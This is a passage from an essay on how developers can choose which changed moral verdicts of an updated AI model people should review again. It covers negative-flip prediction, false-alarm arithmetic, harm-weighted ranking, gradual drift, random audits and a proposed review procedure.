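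However, disagreement doesn't make both answers acceptable. People disagreed about slavery too, and a developer could dismiss almost any embarrassing change by finding a few people who liked the new verdict. Someone also has to act on the verdict. Boerstler and colleagues note that patients care which of them is chosen, even if the person choosing is indifferent between them.

Still, counting contested flips separately avoids the objection, which is only to ignoring them. It is fair to call a flip "negative" when nearly everyone on a recent panel rejects the new verdict, gives the same answer when asked again, and can point to a principle that the verdict violates. People split seven to three on the father's videos a year ago, so for that case it is more accurate to report that the verdict changed, how people split, and when they were asked.

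## Choosing which changed verdicts people should judge again

People waver on close cases, so a panel has to judge each one carefully and more than once. Few developers could afford that for every case after every update. One proposal is to show people the cases where the model's verdict has changed most. This is most appealing for self-revising models, such as those that train on their own ratings of their answers, because they may change many times between human reviews.

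### Predicting which answers got worse

The proposal works only if departures from past behavior are a good guide to mistakes. Sheng and Lu came close to testing this when they looked for signals that predict negative flips on six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They used six pairs of versions, but treated one (Llama 2 to Llama 3) separately because the new model was much stronger. Some of the signals come from a single version, such as the probability it gives its own answer (its confidence). Others come from comparing the two versions, such as how far apart their probabilities are.

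A signal's score is the chance that it ranks a random negative flip above a random case that isn't a negative flip. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect signal would score 1. No signal was always best. Low confidence in the new version worked best on multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on the larger of two tests. Comparisons between versions added most on programming and harder mathematics, though not for every update. Combining several comparisons rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

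Those scores cover only questions that the old version answered correctly, so someone has to know the correct answers in advance. Without that filter, confidence scored 0.59 to 0.63 on the same test, and one measure of the distance between the two versions' probabilities fell from a range of 0.94–1.00 to 0.67–0.77. Any change to a correct answer is a loss, so a measure of change finds nearly all the losses when the filter is applied. Across all questions, the same measure also picks up corrections and swaps of one wrong answer for another. Differences between versions therefore show where a model changed, but are much weaker evidence that it got worse. People reviewing moral verdicts can't apply this filter, because they are still trying to decide which verdict is correct.

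Sheng and Lu also tried a rule that sends the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. The last column of the table shows how accuracy changes when they pick those questions by comparing versions.

| Update and test | Losses caught by low confidence | Caught by comparing versions | Caught by random choice | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, mathematics | 40.0% | 26.7% | 10.0% | −0.3 points |
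| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming | 15.4% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming | 0.0% | 29.4% | 9.8% | +1.8 points |

In the Llama update, the rule repaired 8 of 26 losses but lost about as many of the new model's correct answers. The researchers chose the signals after seeing the results, so the rule would probably do worse on a new update.

None of the six benchmarks tests moral judgment. A one-word moral verdict looks most like a multiple-choice answer, so low confidence is the natural signal to try first. But confidence is also low in close cases, which could fill the review list. Sending risky cases back to the old version would also assume that its moral verdicts should be preferred when in doubt.

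### How many flagged cases really changed

Developers can at least avoid wasting reviewers' time on cases that have not changed. Suppose an update changed the model's tendencies on 30 of 1,000 cases. The developer asks both versions about each case many times and applies a test that detects 80% of real changes and wrongly flags 5% of unchanged cases. The test flags 24 of the 30 changed cases and about 48 of the 970 unchanged ones, so only a third of the flagged cases involve a real change.

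*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) applies the same arithmetic to drug trials. If 10% of the drugs tested work, 36% of the statistically significant results are false. This share rises as real effects get rarer, so a screening test for a condition that affects 1% of people can be wrong about 86% of those it flags.

The stricter 0.1% threshold that Colquhoun recommends would reduce the false alarms to about one, but each case would need more than twice as many answers to keep the same power. Researchers would need fewer answers overall if they asked both versions the 72 flagged cases again and applied the original test to the new answers alone. About 19 of the 24 real changes and two of the 48 false alarms would pass, so roughly nine in ten of the remaining cases would be real changes. However, reviewers would not see 11 of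 the original 30 real changes.

Fresh answers also give a fairer estimate of each shift, because cases often pass a test partly because chance exaggerated their shifts. In Colquhoun's simulations, the significant results put a true difference of 1.0 at 1.14 on average.

This arithmetic assumes a 5% rate for every case, but the Reliable Change Index's rate can be many times higher on close cases. Some of the real changes will also be improvements. If half are, only 12 of the first 72 flagged cases got worse.

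### Which cases to read first

The order of review depends heavily on the measure used to rank the cases. In these three invented cases, people have scored, from 0 to 100, how much harm bad advice could do.

| Case | Probability of "wrong", old to new | Chance of a flip | Excess disagreement | Harm | Shift × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a friend you dislike her fiancé | 0.50 to 0.50 | 50% | 0 points | 5 | 0 |
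| Promising to attend a colleague's farewell party, then skipping it | 0.95 to 0.65 | 37% | 9 points | 1 | 0.3 |
| Leaving a father with dementia alone overnight | 0.99 to 0.89 | 12% | 1 point | 50 | 5 |

Ranking the cases by raw flips puts the fiancé case first, although nothing has changed there. Ranking by excess disagreement puts the party case first. Ranking by stakes puts the father case first, which seems right, because one user in nine would now be told that leaving him is acceptable.

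The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, already thinks about software changes this way. In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), it defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and tells manufacturers to look for unintended effects of a change. According to the National Law Review, the FDA also recommends counting psychological harm, which matters for moral advice.

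Harm scores are themselves moral judgments, so people should set them before they know which verdicts changed. Grave cases also need more answers from the model. Detecting a fall in a verdict's probability from 0.99 to 0.89 with 80% power takes roughly 85 answers per version. If the new version gave only ten answers, all ten would match the earlier verdict about 31% of the time.

Several related verdicts flipping in the same direction are better evidence of moral drift than any single flip. Suppose ten verdicts about caring for elderly parents flip, and nine become milder. If each flip were independent and equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. A reviewer who searched 50 topics with ten flips each would therefore expect to find about one such split by chance. To avoid this problem, developers should define the topics before looking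 at the results. They should also swap the options and reword the questions first, to rule out an effect of format.

Raw flips are the worst of the four guides to which cases people should judge again. A real cluster saves effort, because reading five or six of its cases may show which considerations now count more or less in the model's verdicts. It makes sense to screen out noise using excess disagreement, then read the clusters, and then read the remaining cases in order of stakes.

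### Mistakes that both versions make

When there are only two possible verdicts, two versions that are both wrong about a case give the same verdict, so their shared errors are never flips. In the earlier example of 1,000 moral cases, the new version differed from the reference on 130, and the old version had also differed on 70 of those. A panel that reviewed all 140 flips would therefore find at most 60 of the new version's 130 errors.

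The share can be even smaller in real updates. Sheng and Lu's figures imply that when Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5, the new version got about 1,690 of 3,000 multiple-choice questions wrong, and only 365 of those errors were negative flips. The old version had also got the rest wrong, though sometimes with a different answer.

Asking another company's model to check the verdicts only partly helps, because it may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got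 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

People therefore need to see some cases that did not flip, chosen at random. If 2% of the unflipped verdicts are wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one error is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which reaches 95% at n = 149. For errors that affect 1% of cases, the sample has to be 299. Both figures assume that reviewers recognize every error they see. If they recognize only 80%, they need 186 cases to have the same chance of finding an error that affects 2%. An audit of this size could also easily miss a serious fault confined to a rare subject.

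The audit also gives an estimate of the total number of errors. In the example, the 149 audited cases, out of 860 unflipped ones, would contain about 12 errors. Scaling up gives 12 × 860/149, or about 69 errors among all the unflipped cases. Adding the 60 errors among the flips gives 129, compared with a true total of 130. The estimate from a single audit would typically be within about 35 of the true total.

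### Ten small updates

Slow change can escape review even when both versions' verdicts are on record. Suppose each of ten updates makes a model 1 percentage point more likely to excuse broken promises, and the test reliably detects only shifts of 3 points or more. The test has about a 15% chance of flagging each update, compared with 5% if nothing had changed. Any flag would look like an isolated false positive, and there is about a one-in-five chance that the test would flag none of the ten updates.

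The tenth version is 10 points more lenient than the original, and the same test would almost certainly detect that difference. Excess disagreement increases even more because it depends on the square of the shift. If every case moves equally, it is 0.01 percentage points for each update but 1 percentage point between the original and the tenth version.

Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a company that keeps updating a diagnostic program. The program was scored on two measures, such as the share of sick patients detected and the share of healthy people cleared. Each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating between the two. A rule that compared each update only with the last approved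 version let both measures fall well below their starting levels.

Comparing each update only with the first version failed in another way. When the updates first improved and then alternately declined and recovered, this rule let the program lose much of what it had gained. Feng and colleagues got better control by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far.

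Each new version's moral verdicts should be compared with those of at least the previous version and a fixed early one. The early version isn't a standard of correctness, and comparisons with it will keep flagging changes that the developers intended, so they need a record of those. These comparisons will also pick up random drift, since ten random shifts of 1 point typically leave a net shift of about 3. Similarly, the National Law Review reports that when changes to a medical device accumulate, the FDA wants the device compared with the one it last cleared.

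This comparison is needed even when the values stated in a model's instructions stay the same. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts across 54 separate runs. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing as stated values, even in a GPT-4o run that went through more than 100 versions, although the vocabulary changed. Stroganov measured only the text of the prompts, so the models' verdicts could have changed while the stated values did not.

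### Steadier verdicts and worse judgment

A self-revising model can also become more consistent without judging better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* trained a small Gemma 4 model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. A logic program had first confirmed that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties in each dilemma. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory, then compared them in pairs, in both orders. Its own preferences supplied the reward, and no person graded the arguments during training.

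| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that flipped when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Siding with the narrator, whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Choosing the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row measures consistency and the others measure validity. Reviewers who looked only at unstable verdicts would have had half as many to review, even though accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8). The researchers trained each variant only once, but consistency improved and validity fell in all three.

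The added consistency did not carry over to other tasks. When the trained model judged which of two arguments was better, its preference depended on their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts adopts the easiest premise available, the one in the user's question. A review of changed verdicts would miss this tendency wherever both versions had it. Developers therefore need tests that present the same conflict from each party's side, and some cases with well-supported answers.

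### A possible review procedure

The following steps are a synthesis of the evidence, and no published study seems to have tested them together.

1. Before the update, group the cases by topic, have people score the harm of a bad verdict, and write down which changes the developers intend.
2. Ask the new version, the last version and a fixed early version every case many times, in several wordings and with the options swapped. Ask the grave cases most often.
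3. Flag cases and topics that moved by more than repeat disagreement explains, then confirm them with fresh answers.
4. Put topics that moved in one direction first, followed by single cases in order of shift times harm.
5. Mix in at least 149 randomly chosen cases that did not flip, without telling reviewers which they are.
6. Have at least three people judge each case before they see any model's verdict. Pass disputed cases to more experienced reviewers, and repeat some cases later to measure how much the reviewers waver.
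7. Estimate the total number of errors from both groups of cases, then decide whether to accept the update, correct it or return to the old version.
8. Renew the reference verdicts, especially on subjects where public opinion may be changing.

Some of these steps come from systems in which a language model grades other programs' output. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) keeps the first human review blind to prevent anchoring, and reveals the model's reasoning only when a disputed case goes to a second reviewer. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), people doing weekly reviews repeatedly found kinds of failure that had not shown up in the agreement scores, which stayed within the normal human range. The team also kept the previous grading rules in case it needed them again. For the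 last step, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) collects small sets of new human preferences on questions where values seem likely to have shifted.

### The case for choosing at random

A simpler alternative is to draw every case at random. The evidence that targeted selection does better is mixed, and most of it concerns choosing examples for training. Zolfaghari Bengar, Raducanu and van de Weijer (2021), in *When Deep Learners Change Their Mind*, requested human labels for the images on which a classifier changed its answer most often during training. With 30% of the images labeled, this method reached 90.7% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for random selection. On a harder set, the figures were 60.7% and 58.5%. *Semi-Supervised Active Learning with Temporal Output Discrepancy* (2021) uses a similar signal, the difference between a model's outputs at two stages of training.

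Results with language models have been less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing pairs of answers for preference training: at random and by the model's uncertainty. Choosing by uncertainty brought no consistent gain and took about 20 times as long per round, although it protected one small model from occasional collapses in ability. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, also found no selection method that reliably beat random sampling.

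In the closest moral example, *MM-SCALE* (2026) collected people's moral ratings of actions in pictured scenes and asked them to reconsider any rating that differed from a model's by at least one point on a five-point scale. Ratings differed by that much in 24% of 21,977 scenarios, but people changed only 6.9% of the ratings they reconsidered. They were not also asked to reconsider a random set of other ratings, so we cannot tell whether they were more likely to change ratings the model disagreed with than ratings chosen at random.

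Random samples also give an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, and a model cannot learn to avoid review by keeping its verdicts steady. However, any one sample may be unrepresentative. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) found that random subsets often estimate benchmark scores well, but that the estimates are unstable, partly because a subset may be easier or harder than the full test for every model. Comparing both versions on the same random cases removes much of this problem.

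Targeting flips still finds more errors when errors are more common among flips than among other cases. In the example of 1,000 cases, 43% of the flips were errors, compared with 8% of the other cases. Reviewing all 140 flips and 149 random others would uncover about 72 errors, whereas reviewing 289 random cases from the full set would uncover about 38. If people could reasonably judge most flips either way, most of this advantage would disappear.

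The best choice therefore depends on the budget. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Model Hacking* that statistical tests using only 100 human labels gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers added model-made labels without correcting for their errors. The smaller samples could still miss real effects. A developer who can afford only 100 human judgments should probably draw all the cases at random, and one who can afford several hundred should divide them between confirmed changes and a random audit.
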